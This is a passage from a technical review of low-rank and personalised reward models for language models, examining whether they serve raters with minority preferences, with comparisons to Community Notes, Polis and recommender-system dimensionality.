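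An error like this also hides the problem that minority raters face. In the data, raters with rare preferences always reject the badly formatted responses, as everyone else does, so a model that predicts choices from punctuation appears to serve all raters equally well.

Later papers that reuse the code could have the same fault, but *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* shows no sign of it. Its LoRe baseline scores 60.0% on PRISM and its ordinary reward model 60.1%. Leaked formatting should have raised both scores far higher. If an ordinary reward model in any other paper scores far above the low 60s on PRISM, the data probably contain a leak.

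### Why the personal terms might add nothing

Raters' choices may contain little stable personal preference beyond what everyone shares. When Eldagla and colleagues refitted the model on different splits of the Community Alignment data, each rater's direction stayed close to the population direction, and the differences between the two weren't reproducible across splits.

Kirk and colleagues have evidence that PRISM raters have different preferences. Raters who had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different responses. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a rater's first choice among four only 45% of the time. But inconsistent scoring would also produce some of this disagreement. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring with a slider adds noise, because it takes more mental effort than picking a winner.

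Lack of data is a plausible explanation for PRISM but a weaker one for Community Alignment. In the linear approximation, the squared size of the noise in a rater's $K$ weights is about $cK/n$. With $K=8$ and $n=135$ training comparisons, this is 0.06 at $c=1$ and 0.24 at $c=4$, so a personal preference of squared length 1 inside the shared basis would stand out. With 15 comparisons, it is between 0.5 and 2.1, so the noise could easily hide the same preference.

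The personal terms are also limited to the shared basis, because a rater's departure from the population is $V\delta_u$, a mixture of the same $K$ directions that everyone uses. The null result therefore applies only to the part of a rater's preferences that the basis can express, and the rest is untested.

This matters most if raters are unusual in different ways. Suppose each of the 200 raters has a personal preference of equal strength, and these preferences all point in unrelated directions. A basis with $K=20$ can then capture at most 20 of the 200 directions, or 10% of the total squared weight, and a basis with $K=8$ can capture at most 4%. The personal terms would add almost nothing, and a researcher could conclude that raters have no personal preferences even though every rater is a minority rater.

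The description doesn't make clear whether the directions used to compare one rater with another lie in the shared basis. If they do, the comparison has this problem too. If they don't, each direction could point anywhere, but it has 4,096 entries and the typical rater has a few hundred comparisons at most, so a separate fit would be mostly noise.

The responses may also not have differed in the ways minority raters care about. Most PRISM turns after the first compare two outputs of the same model, and Kirk and colleagues report that these are more alike in style and content than responses from different models. They also told every model to stay within about 50 words, which leaves little room for differences in detail or structure. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* treats the collection method as a limit on what a model can learn. The obvious remedy is to collect more varied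 candidate responses.

Embeddings can fail to capture differences between responses. Eldagla and colleagues used frozen embeddings from only one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers trained it to predict preferences in general, so it may represent features that matter to most people better than features that matter to a few.

Finally, the results are averages, which can hide a few badly served raters. If 4 of the 200 raters gained ten points each from their personal terms, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about the reported margin of 0.19. A gain of 20 points for 10 raters would raise it by a full point, which the test would have detected. The null result therefore makes a large benefit for 5% of raters unlikely, but the test could have missed a large benefit for 2%.

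The average gain from personal terms also doesn't show how accurately the model predicts each rater's choices. If the personal terms add nothing for a rater, the average gain is the same whether the population direction predicts that rater's choices 40% or 70% of the time. Eldagla and colleagues don't report accuracy for the worst-served raters, which would be difficult to measure with so little data. With 45 held-out comparisons, the standard error of a rater's accuracy is about 7 points, and with PRISM's 15 it is about 12. Some raters would appear badly served by chance even if the model were equally accurate for everyone.

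### Gains that other studies report

Shenfeld and colleagues report that a few shared reward functions are enough on PRISM. They plotted the 50 largest eigenvalues of the raters' preference matrix and found an "elbow", the point after which the curve flattens, at about six. The accuracy of their reward model also improved little beyond six functions. They suggest using the elbow to choose $K$ quickly.

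But GPT-4o generated the preferences in that matrix. Real PRISM raters didn't judge the same responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4o each rater's profile and asked which response that person would prefer, simulating 50 raters for each pair. The elbow therefore reflects GPT-4o's predictions of PRISM raters' preferences, and the raters' real preferences may need a different number of directions.

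Even with real data, the elbow would be a poor way to choose $K$ for minority raters. By the squared-weight rule, a small group's direction usually falls in the flat part of the curve. Choosing $K$ at the elbow discards that part on the assumption that it is noise.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a study with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. The researchers used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights on reward functions they had learned from simulated raters. The other 15 comparisons paired GPT-4o's ordinary answer with a revision of it that suited those weights. Volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

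The study found a gain with real people, but it can't show that personal weights caused it. The revised responses may have been better for everyone, either because GPT-4o had a second attempt or because most volunteers shared a taste, such as for a more engaging style. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to show volunteers a revision suited to the population direction or to another volunteer.

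Some volunteers preferred the personalised response nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their functions covered only a few attributes, so for some people there may have been no way to improve on the ordinary answer. A large off-basis part would produce this near-indifference, but 15 test comparisons per person are too few to tell it from chance.

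The variational method takes a different approach to scarce data. An encoder network turns each of a rater's comparisons into a probability distribution over a shared space of preferences, then combines these distributions and gives more weight to the more certain ones. The rater's weights on the $K$ reward functions depend on how close the result lies to a distribution for each function. The method also makes predictions less confident when those functions disagree about a pair. Where $\mu$ is the weighted average of the reward gaps from the $K$ functions and $s^2$ is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

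$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

Suppose a rater puts half of their weight on a function that gives a gap of 3 and half on one that gives a gap of −1. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing the first response. The variance is 4, so the method lowers the prediction to 65%. When the model can describe a minority rater only as a spread-out mixture of other people's preferences, this adjustment makes its wrong predictions less confident, but the model still lacks a direction for that rater's preferences.

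On PRISM, the method predicts 61.8% of held-out choices, while one reward model shared by all raters predicts 60.1%. PAL, the best competing method in the table apart from Shenfeld and colleagues' own, predicts 60.8%. On the Reddit summary data, with 150 training comparisons per rater, the method reaches 62.9% and the shared model 60.9%. Its predicted probabilities on PRISM are also more accurate, with the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies falling from 8.4 points to 2.7.

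A gain of 1.7 points on PRISM is evidence against a strict null result, but it may come from a better shared model. Eldagla and colleagues gained 6 points over LoRe on Community Alignment with better regularisation, and none of that gain came from personal terms. In the variational method, removing either the confidence adjustment or the rule that keeps the $K$ distributions apart lowers PRISM accuracy to 58.2%, below that of the single shared reward model. These training details affect accuracy more than the choice between a personal and a shared model.

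The results for new raters also suggest that the gain comes from the part of the model that all raters share. The method's lead over PAL is largest, at 1.9 points, when each new rater supplies only one comparison. One comparison carries almost no information about a person's preferences, so a lead that came from learning them should grow with more comparisons. The paper doesn't test the method with every rater's weights replaced by the population average or by another rater's weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on knowing who the rater is.

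## Which groups carry the error

A reward model may badly serve a demographic group, such as older people or people from one country. It may also fail people who share a taste or a value but are otherwise unlike one another. A developer can ask raters for their age, but raters may not know whether their preferences are rare.

No arXiv preprint appears to report a low-rank reward model's error by age, sex, country, religion or politics. Eldagla and colleagues average accuracy over all raters in their main results. Related measurements suggest that demographic traits only weakly predict an individual's preferences, so much of the error may fall on groups that demographic categories don't capture.

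### The nearest measurements

The closest measurement comes from a model with a single shared reward. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, took a reward model trained on pooled PRISM data and fitted two numbers for each of 1,394 raters, to predict the score from 0 to 100 that the rater gave each response:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_u\, r(x,y) + \beta_u$$

The slope $\alpha_u$ measures how strongly a rater's scores follow the shared reward, and the offset $\beta_u$ is the rater's score for a response with a reward of zero. The offset cancels when a rater compares two responses, so for comparisons this is a low-rank model with $K=1$ and signed weights. Raj pulls both numbers towards the population average, more strongly for raters with less data. This lowers the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3.

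Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explains the fitted offsets and slopes. After correcting for multiple tests, only gender had an effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. If half the raters are men and half are women, the two groups' average offsets differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. No trait had a detectable effect on the slopes, which are the only part that affects comparisons. The improvement in prediction error was also stable across demographic subsets.

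These results measure how strongly raters follow one common reward. They can't show whether older raters value something that younger raters ignore, because detecting that would require a second direction. The fitted numbers also contain estimation noise, which lowers the share of variance that any trait can explain. It is unclear how Raj tested political orientation, because *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) lists nine demographic features in PRISM and politics is not one of them.

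Only one of the 1,394 raters in PRISM had a negative slope, so hardly anyone seems to oppose the common reward outright, although pulling estimates towards the average makes negative slopes rarer. This pull improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%. Raj warns that the pull is strongest for raters with little data, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented populations, and recommends auditing minority raters separately when extreme views matter to a decision.

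In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and report its preference margin by education level. The margin is the log-probability the model gives the preferred response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the education groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have below-average margins.

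This fits the idea that training neglects small groups, but the evidence is weak. Imai and colleagues tested on 425 comparisons per dataset, so a group that supplies 2% of the data has only about eight test comparisons. A low margin also doesn't imply a wrong prediction, since a model can rank every pair correctly by a small margin.

### Demographics and individual preferences

Demographic groups differ in their average preferences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranks chatbots separately for each demographic group. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Ranks can exaggerate differences, because a small change in score can move a chatbot past several others of similar quality.

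PRISM raters born in one region ranked Mistral-7B higher than raters overall did. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which uses a language model to summarise choices as written principles, suggests that these raters liked concise answers. But the summary used 30 comparisons in which raters from that region had preferred Mistral-7B, so it may reflect that model's style more than the region's tastes.

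A real difference between group averages can be of little use for predicting what one person wants. Suppose 55% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer a brief answer to a detailed one. Guessing each rater's choice from their age would be right only 55% of the time. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's view from a group's average.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, tested this on PRISM. They asked OpenAI's model o3 to predict raters' choices in a 15% sample of the data and varied what they told it about each rater:

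| What o3 knew about the rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographics (age, gender, religion, ethnicity, location and others) | 63.3% |
| Persona that o3 inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| Stated wishes for how an AI should answer | 64.2% |
| Persona, stated wishes and stated priorities together | 66.2% |

Nine demographic facts added 0.9 points. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 models as judges, demographics added 0.9 points for the 8B model and 0.2 for the 70B model, gains about as large as the standard errors. Examples of the rater's past choices added 4.2 and 3.1 points, respectively.

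*PRISM-X* (Kirk et al.) describes a rater whose record lists him as a retired man aged 55 to 64 who has never married, has a vocational education and speaks English natively. In his own description, he says that people are stronger when they work together, which nothing in his demographic record would suggest.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) covers other annotation tasks. It measures agreement between language models and human raters by κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In one experiment, telling a Llama model the rater's gender raised κ from 0.347 to 0.350, and giving the models all the attributes at once made agreement substantially worse. In another, a trained linear classifier did best when it used age, but telling Gemma the rater's age cut its κ from 0.248 to 0.152. A language model may apply a stereotype that the raters don't fit. These experiments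 therefore test how well language models use demographic facts, and a method trained on real raters might learn more from those facts.

Preferences also vary widely within countries. In the survey behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, participants chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three responses were written to express different values, and the fourth was an ordinary response from a Llama model. Most prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, or values of physical and economic security with values of self-expression. In all five countries, scores centred on a balance between the opposing values, and a substantial share of participants fell into each of the four combinations of values.

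Some of this spread is noise. Assuming an even split of prompts, each participant made about seven choices on each of the two contrasts. If people picked among the three written responses at random, their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Many people with no firm values would land clearly in one of the four combinations by chance.

The gap this study found in existing preference data affects people who hold particular values, whichever country they live in. When researchers sampled four responses to a prompt from one chatbot, on average only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values and 30% included one that emphasised security, so raters seldom get the chance to choose such responses. A traditional rater would be affected whether they live in France, Brazil or a mostly secular neighbourhood in the United States.

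### Audits of ordinary reward models

Elle tested whose opinions seven open reward models favour. For each survey question, Elle scored every answer with each model and converted the scores into shares that sum to one, with larger shares for higher rewards. Elle measured how closely these shares matched the answers of 60 demographic groups in OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from US opinion surveys, and of 60 groups in PRISM. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

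The choice of reward model affected the score most. For PRISM raters as a whole, the score ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the groups that one model matched best were largely the ones other models matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and near zero for US citizenship (0.05). The models matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

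Part of this ranking may reflect how much each group's members agree with one another. Suppose a reward model gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a share of 50%. A group that splits 55 to 45 is 5 points away from the model, while a group that splits 90 to 10 is 40 points away, whichever answer it prefers. Groups with strong shared views would then score badly with every model that favors neither answer. Elle's result may still reflect real bias, but the score doesn't separate bias from this effect.

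*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares the average reward that models give to texts from different groups. Every model had statistically significant differences between groups. For Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which ranked first on RewardBench, the averages differed significantly within 24 of 28 pairs of groups, and the largest normalised gap was 12.49%. The best reward models had smaller gaps.

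These gaps don't measure error. One group's texts may be better, and an average reward doesn't take into account what the group's members prefer. The paper also plots its scores by subject, so its groups appear to be fields of writing, and differences between fields are not direct evidence about age, sex or religion.

### Accuracy for groups defined by preferences

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring error for groups that share preferences. Their reward model, P-GenRM, is a language model with no shared basis. It reads three of a rater's past choices, writes an analysis of what the rater wants, turns the analysis into a weighted list of criteria and scores the responses against that list. The researchers embedded the analyses and sorted them into 50 clusters, which they call user prototypes.

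Prototype sizes range from 18 to 930 samples, with a median of 105, on a 720-rater subset of PRISM that other researchers had filtered for hard comparisons that depend on personal taste. P-GenRM's accuracy is 65.32% when every sample counts equally and 65.21% when every prototype counts equally. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't favour the majority.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model seems less evenly accurate across prototypes in the same test. The version built on Llama 3.1 70B predicts 63.4% of choices correctly when averaged by sample and 60.6% when averaged by prototype, which suggests that it does worse on the small prototypes. A loss summed over all comparisons should produce this pattern. The comparison by prototype leaves out PAL, the only baseline that represents each rater using shared components. Among the versions built on the 8B model, PAL was less accurate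 overall than the ordinary model, at 56.7% against 63.3%.

P-GenRM's accuracy ranges from 58% to 75% across prototypes, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at least 3.8 points even if accuracy were the same for every prototype, because the average prototype has only 155 samples. The spread therefore gives no sign of real differences between prototypes, but the test could miss them. The smallest quarter of the prototypes hold at most a tenth of the samples. If accuracy for that quarter were five points lower than for the rest, the average by sample and the average by prototype would differ by only about one point, and the standard error of the average by prototype is 0.64 points.

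The near-equality contrasts with the simulations, where accuracy rose steeply with support rate. One reason is that small prototypes do not necessarily contain unusual preferences. In the simulations, minority raters' choices directly contradicted the majority's, but the prototypes group analyses with similar wording. A rater who likes clear and useful answers to philosophical questions may fall into a small prototype because few people ask such questions, even while agreeing with most raters about which answer is better.

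The same rater can also belong to several prototypes, because P-GenRM writes a new analysis for each question, so prototypes group situations as well as people. Zhang and colleagues show one person's analyses for a request for music and a question about moral responsibility. Helpfulness has the largest weight in both, but the music analysis rewards creativity and the moral one rewards openness to several viewpoints.

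The grouping also depends on the model being evaluated. If P-GenRM's written analysis wrongly attributes common tastes to an unusual rater, that rater ends up in a large prototype. The error then slightly lowers that prototype's accuracy and does not appear in any small group's results. The simulations avoid this problem because Zhao and colleagues defined the minority from the raters' known preferences.

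The model's design may also explain part of the difference. P-GenRM uses a rater's own past choices for each prediction, so it depends less on other raters with the same tastes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the rater's own preferences with those of eight similar raters, accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%, below that of the ordinary model. Some of this drop may have occurred because the other raters' choices were about unrelated topics. Adding eight similar raters to sixteen analyses of the rater's own choices raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.1%, but adding sixteen similar raters lowered it to 64.6%.

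### How a group average hides a badly served subgroup

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of errors that cancel. Two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates predicts the overall rate of 50% exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

Comparing accuracy across demographic groups can miss errors on raters with uncommon preferences. Suppose a reward model serves 100 women and 100 men. In each group, 90 raters have common preferences, and the model correctly predicts 70% of their choices. The other 10 have uncommon preferences, and the model correctly predicts 30% of theirs. Accuracy is 66% for both sexes, so an audit by sex would show no gap, although the model mispredicts most of the choices made by the 20 raters with uncommon preferences.

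The fairness definitions in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) wouldn't detect this either. That method constrains reward training so that measures such as the probability of matching human preferences are about equal across demographic groups. In the example, these measures are already equal for women and men. Splitting the raters further by age or religion doesn't help if people with uncommon preferences are spread evenly across those groups too. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that finer groups have fewer respondents, which makes estimates less certain.

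A small demographic gap can also result from a much larger gap between raters with common and uncommon preferences. Suppose accuracy is 70% for raters with common preferences and 30% for raters with uncommon ones. If 5% of the women and 15% of the men have uncommon preferences, accuracy is 68% for women and 64% for men, so an audit by gender finds a gap of only 4 points. In general, the demographic gap equals the gap between the two kinds of rater multiplied by the difference in how common the uncommon preferences are in each demographic group.

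The distribution of accuracy across raters reveals more, but only next to what chance would produce. Suppose each of the 200 raters in the original example has 15 held-out comparisons, the median in Eldagla and colleagues' split of PRISM. This table compares that example with a population in which the model predicts every rater's choices 66% of the time:

| Statistic | Model equally accurate for all | Hidden subgroup |
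|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for women and for men | 66% and 66% | 66% and 66% |
| Standard deviation of measured accuracy across raters | 12 points | 17 points |
| Raters with fewer than half of their choices predicted | 20 | 28 |
| Raters with a third or fewer predicted | 2 | 15 |

The count of raters below 50% is a poor guide to whether the model serves some raters worse than others, because 20 of the 200 would fall below 50% by chance even if it served everyone equally. The extreme tail and the standard deviation clearly separate these two cases. A report on a low-rank model could give both measures, along with the values expected from chance, without collecting demographic data.

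These statistics show that some raters are badly served, but not who they are. Some raters may also have low accuracy because they choose inconsistently, which no model can fix. Plotting accuracy against support rate, as Zhao and colleagues did for simulated raters, would help to separate these raters from those with rare preferences. Raters with rare preferences disagree with other people consistently, so their choices on one set of comparisons predict their choices on another, unlike those of careless raters.

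Researchers can't calculate support rates from PRISM because its raters almost never judged the same responses. They could from Community Alignment, which has more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least ten people judged. They would need to estimate support rate and accuracy from separate parts of each rater's comparisons. Otherwise a careless choice against the majority would lower both numbers, and accuracy would appear to rise with support even if all the raters had the same preferences.

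## Deployed rating systems that use few dimensions

Several widely used systems compress each person's opinions into a few numbers. They use the same underlying mathematics as low-rank reward models, but they model ratings or votes, and none of them produces a reward for training a language model. Community Notes, on the social network X, places each rater on a single axis. Polis, a tool for public consultations, gives each participant two coordinates. Recommender systems often use tens or hundreds of dimensions, which can still be too few to capture their raters' tastes.

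### How a note earns its place on X

The Community Notes program relies on volunteers. Some of them attach short explanatory notes to posts that they find misleading, and others rate each note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). The algorithm predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The global mean $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, and the rater intercept $i_u$ measures how lenient the rater is. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single axis, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of the axis and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept $i_n$ measures how helpful raters find the note beyond what their leniency and their side explain.

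The last term is a low-rank model with $K=1$ and signed weights. Training minimises the squared error over all observed ratings, plus penalties on large intercepts and factors. According to the online explainer *Community Notes by X*, the penalty on intercepts is much heavier, so the fitted model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as possible. A note gets a high intercept only if raters on both sides like it.

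A note earns Helpful status and appears under the post for everyone when its intercept reaches about 0.4. X also uses a second model that can delay a note for up to 180 minutes if it predicts the note will lose that status, but the matrix factorization always determines the final status.

This design protects a minority whose disagreement runs along the axis. Suppose 90 raters chose Helpful (1) for a note and ten chose Not Helpful (0). If we ignore the penalties and differences in leniency, and put left-leaning raters at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1, the intercept depends on the fitted rating at the midpoint, 0. If the ten are the only right-leaning raters, the left averages 1 and the right averages 0, so the fitted rating at the midpoint is 0.5. If the ten object for a reason unrelated to left and right, each side has five of them and 45 satisfied raters, so both sides average 0.9 and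 the fitted rating at the midpoint is also 0.9. The same ten objections lower the note's score by 0.5 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second.

### Leaving out raters who disagree with the outcome

Besides averaging such objections away, the algorithm drops some raters' ratings. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the program's public documentation, describes the main model as two matrix factorizations with a filter between them. The algorithm scores each rater by how well their ratings matched the notes' provisional outcomes from the first fit, drops the ratings of low scorers, and fits the model again. An older version of the documentation explains that Community Notes counts only ratings made before a note received its status, so raters can't improve their scores by copying a known result.

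X says the filter selects people who are good at recognising notes that appeal to different points of view, and that it makes manipulation harder. Raters who always vote with one party, or who vote at random, will often be wrong about which notes succeed. But the filter can also remove a sincere rater whose objections lie off the axis. In the second case above, the note would probably succeed, which would count against all ten objectors. If this happened often enough, the second fit would leave them out and the note's midpoint rating would rise from 0.9 to 1.

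A low-rank reward model treats a minority rater's unexplained choices as noise but keeps them in the data, whereas this algorithm deletes them. Adding a second axis after the filter would also help less, because some of the raters whose disagreement defines that axis would already be gone. The outlier-task estimators that shorten the longest vectors have a similar side effect, since they don't distinguish an attack from an unusual opinion either.

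It is unclear how often the filter removes sincere minority raters. A rater with one unusual conviction may agree with the outcome on most notes, which are about other topics, and so keep a high score.

### Separate models for regions and topics

X originally said it used one factor because its dataset was very small, and it expected to add more factors as the data grew. By March 2025 the public data contained 135 million ratings. In June 2026 the R Street Institute, a US think tank, still described raters as occupying a single latent dimension in *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

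X runs several copies of the same model on different subsets of the ratings instead of adding dimensions to one model. The Core model covers areas where the program is well established, such as the United States. It uses ratings from people in those areas, on notes that received most of their ratings there. An Expansion model covers areas where the program is newer. The file *sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py* also sets up 14 scorers for separate groups of raters.

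A rater may side with the left on one conflict and with the right on another, and a single position can't represent both. X addresses this with topic models. It assigns posts to topics using keywords and a classifier, then fits a separate model to each topic's notes, so the same rater can have a different position in each. Each topic still gets only one axis, even if it divides people in two independent ways.

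The topic models leave out the rater filter. According to Community Notes, they have less data and perform best without the filter, which tends to remove too many ratings for them to make confident predictions. Leaving it out also keeps dissenting raters in the fit. In February 2025, X made it harder for a post to leave a topic. A post that contains one of a topic's keywords now stays there unless the classifier scores "unassigned" above 0.99, up from 0.85.

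According to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced in November 2025 a pilot of a new way to aggregate note scores. The comment links the pilot to complaints that notes appear too slowly, which is a separate issue from the model's number of dimensions.

### What the axis measures in 13 countries

X developed the system in the United States, where one left–right dimension describes most political disagreement. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) tests how it works elsewhere by refitting the published model to 133 million ratings from 821,250 raters. The paper also estimates the political positions of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed, without using any ratings. It then uses an expert survey of parties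 to convert those positions into a left–right dimension and an anti-elite dimension, which measures criticism of elites and institutions.

In the United States, the axis closely follows party lines. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. Across the 13 countries, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested how well a post author's position on the country's main political division predicted which side of the axis a note fell on. The area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, averaged 0.808 and ranged from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland.

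The axis therefore follows each country's strongest division, as the squared-weight rule predicts, and that division isn't always left against right. In Japan and Brazil it also lines up with attitudes towards elites. A combined axis can make people with unusual combinations of views look neutral. If it gives equal weight to being right-wing and being anti-elite, a left-wing critic of elites scores −1 + 1 = 0 and a right-wing defender of elites scores 1 − 1 = 0, although they disagree on both questions.

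Using both political dimensions instead of only the main division raised the AUC from 0.808 to 0.813. This small gain doesn't show that a second dimension is unimportant, because the test measures how well political positions predict the side of an axis that the model has already chosen. Disagreement that the axis leaves out can't affect the result.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti focus on disagreement along the axis, where the algorithm favors neither side and a factual note may stay hidden because one side rejects it. Among notes that called a post misleading, 12.0% reached Helpful status, 2.8% reached Not Helpful status and 85.2% remained undecided. In the United States, 39.0% of notes about scams and impersonation became visible, compared with 6.0% of notes about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5% of notes about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. When the axis doesn't capture a disagreement,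 a note can appear even though a small group consistently rejects it. The audit doesn't estimate how often this happens.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings, because counting the notes it wrongly shows or hides requires knowing which notes are truly helpful. In these simulations, the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of helpful notes and was highly sensitive to biased raters. The results are evidence about wrongly hidden notes more than about raters with rare views.

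### Polis and the opinions off its map

Polis is open-source software that governments and civic groups use for online consultations. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements from others. Polis runs principal component analysis on the table of votes, uses the first two components to place each participant on a map, and groups participants who are close together. Organisers look for statements that people in different groups accept.

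The map keeps the two directions along which votes vary most, so whether it shows a group's disagreement depends on both the group's size and the number of statements about its concern. With agreement coded as +1 and disagreement as −1, a division has a variance of $4p(1-p)m$ if a share $p$ of participants consistently vote one way on $m$ related statements and everyone else votes the other way. An evenly split issue contributes 1 per statement, while an issue that sets 10% of participants against the rest contributes 0.36.

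Suppose a Polis consultation has two evenly split issues, one with ten statements and one with eight, and a third issue on which 10% of participants disagree with everyone else. If the three divisions are unrelated and everyone votes on every statement, the third issue needs at least 23 statements to displace the eight-statement issue from Polis's two-dimensional map. With 15 statements, its variance is 5.4, compared with 8 for the eight-statement issue, so it does not appear on the map.

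The votes of the 10% on the other two issues then determine their positions, which spreads them across the four groups that those issues create. Each group appears to favour the majority's position on the third issue by 90% to 10%. One of Polis's consensus scores multiplies together the shares of agreement in each group, which here gives $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. If the 10% had formed their own group, the product would have included a factor near zero, and the statement would not have counted as common ground.

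The system keeps the original votes, so an organiser can look at the results for a single statement, see that 10% disagreed, and recover the missing group by examining further components. There is less chance of this with a low-rank reward model, because a chatbot trained on it receives only the fitted rewards. Participants can also make their concern appear on the map by submitting more statements about it, much as the simulated readers in the Goodreads experiment lifted niche books by adding data.

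People can read a two-dimensional map, and a consultation may not need more dimensions if its aim is to show the main divisions. Leaving out the other dimensions becomes serious when organisers treat agreement across the groups on the map as agreement across all groups.

### How dimensions affect recommendations

Recommender systems often multiply a vector for the rater by a vector for the item, as a low-rank reward model does. Developers choose the length of these vectors, $K$. In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) trained matrix factorization models with $K$ from 64 to 4,096 on film ratings (MovieLens) and song plays (the Million Song Dataset), and from 8 to 512 on product reviews (Epinions).

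On all three datasets, models with small $K$ recommended items that were much more popular than those recommended by models with larger $K$. On MovieLens and Epinions, where variety was also measured, models with larger $K$ could cover more of the catalogue and spread recommendations more evenly across items. Some pairs of models had almost the same accuracy but very different coverage. A developer who compares only average accuracy could therefore choose the smaller model, which takes less compute to run, without noticing that it rarely recommends niche items.

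Ohsaka and Togashi also simulated what happens when a system learns from its own recommendations. They trained each model on half of every rater's known likes and recommended 50 items per rater. Any recommended items that the rater was known to like joined the training data for the next round. Models with larger $K$ discovered more of what raters liked, and the gap grew over the first few rounds. On MovieLens, models with $K=128$ and $K=256$ did worse than one with $K=64$ in the first round, which is the only round an ordinary evaluation covers, and better afterwards. With $K=64$ on the song data, the system kept learning about raters, but from a small proportion of the songs.

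The paper explains the result by counting the rankings that a model can produce. With $K=1$, each item has a single number, and a rater can only sort the items by that number or in reverse. With more directions, the boundary between preferring item A and preferring item B is a flat surface through the origin of the space of rater vectors. The surfaces for all pairs of items cut the space into regions, and every rater in the same region gets the same ranking. For $M$ items, the number of regions is at most

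$$2\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\binom{\binom{M}{2}-1}{i}.$$

With two dimensions ($K=2$), a rating system can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible orders of four items. The same count applies to a low-rank reward model, because each response has one score for each shared direction. With eight responses to a prompt, two shared directions allow at most 56 of the 40,320 possible rankings, and three allow at most 758. Training fits the shared directions to the raters in the training data, so the available rankings will tend to resemble common preferences.

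Ohsaka and Togashi bound the number of possible lists of a rater's top $L$ items by $M^{\min(L,\,2K)}$. For top-ten lists, this bound restricts nothing once $K$ is 5 or more, because there are fewer than $M^{10}$ such lists anyway. The bound also limits only how many lists are possible, not which ones, so a model could satisfy it and still be unable to produce the list that a minority rater needs.

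A second theorem restricts the model at any $K$. Suppose a rater prefers two popular items to a niche one, and a fourth item's vector lies between those of the popular items. The rater's score for the fourth item is then a weighted average of two scores that both exceed the niche item's score, so the model must rank the fourth item above the niche one too. The model may therefore be unable to represent a rater who likes most popular films but prefers one obscure film to a typical popular one. The set of items that the model must rank above the niche items grows with the number of popular or niche items.

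These experiments vary $K$ on real data, which few studies of reward models do, but they measure popularity, coverage and average accuracy, so they don't show how much each minority rater lost. Larger models also need more data and careful regularization. Raters in these datasets typically supply much more information than PRISM raters, for whom extra directions have not yet produced a reliable gain.

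### A repair that missed the worst-served raters

*Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) does look at individual raters. It addresses "mainstream bias", a recommender's tendency to work better for people with common tastes. The method starts from DeepCoNN, a neural network that predicts a rater's scores from review text, and adds a component that must reconstruct each rater's review text from the short vector that represents the rater. The vector therefore has to keep information about what is distinctive in a person's reviews, even when that information does little to improve the average prediction.

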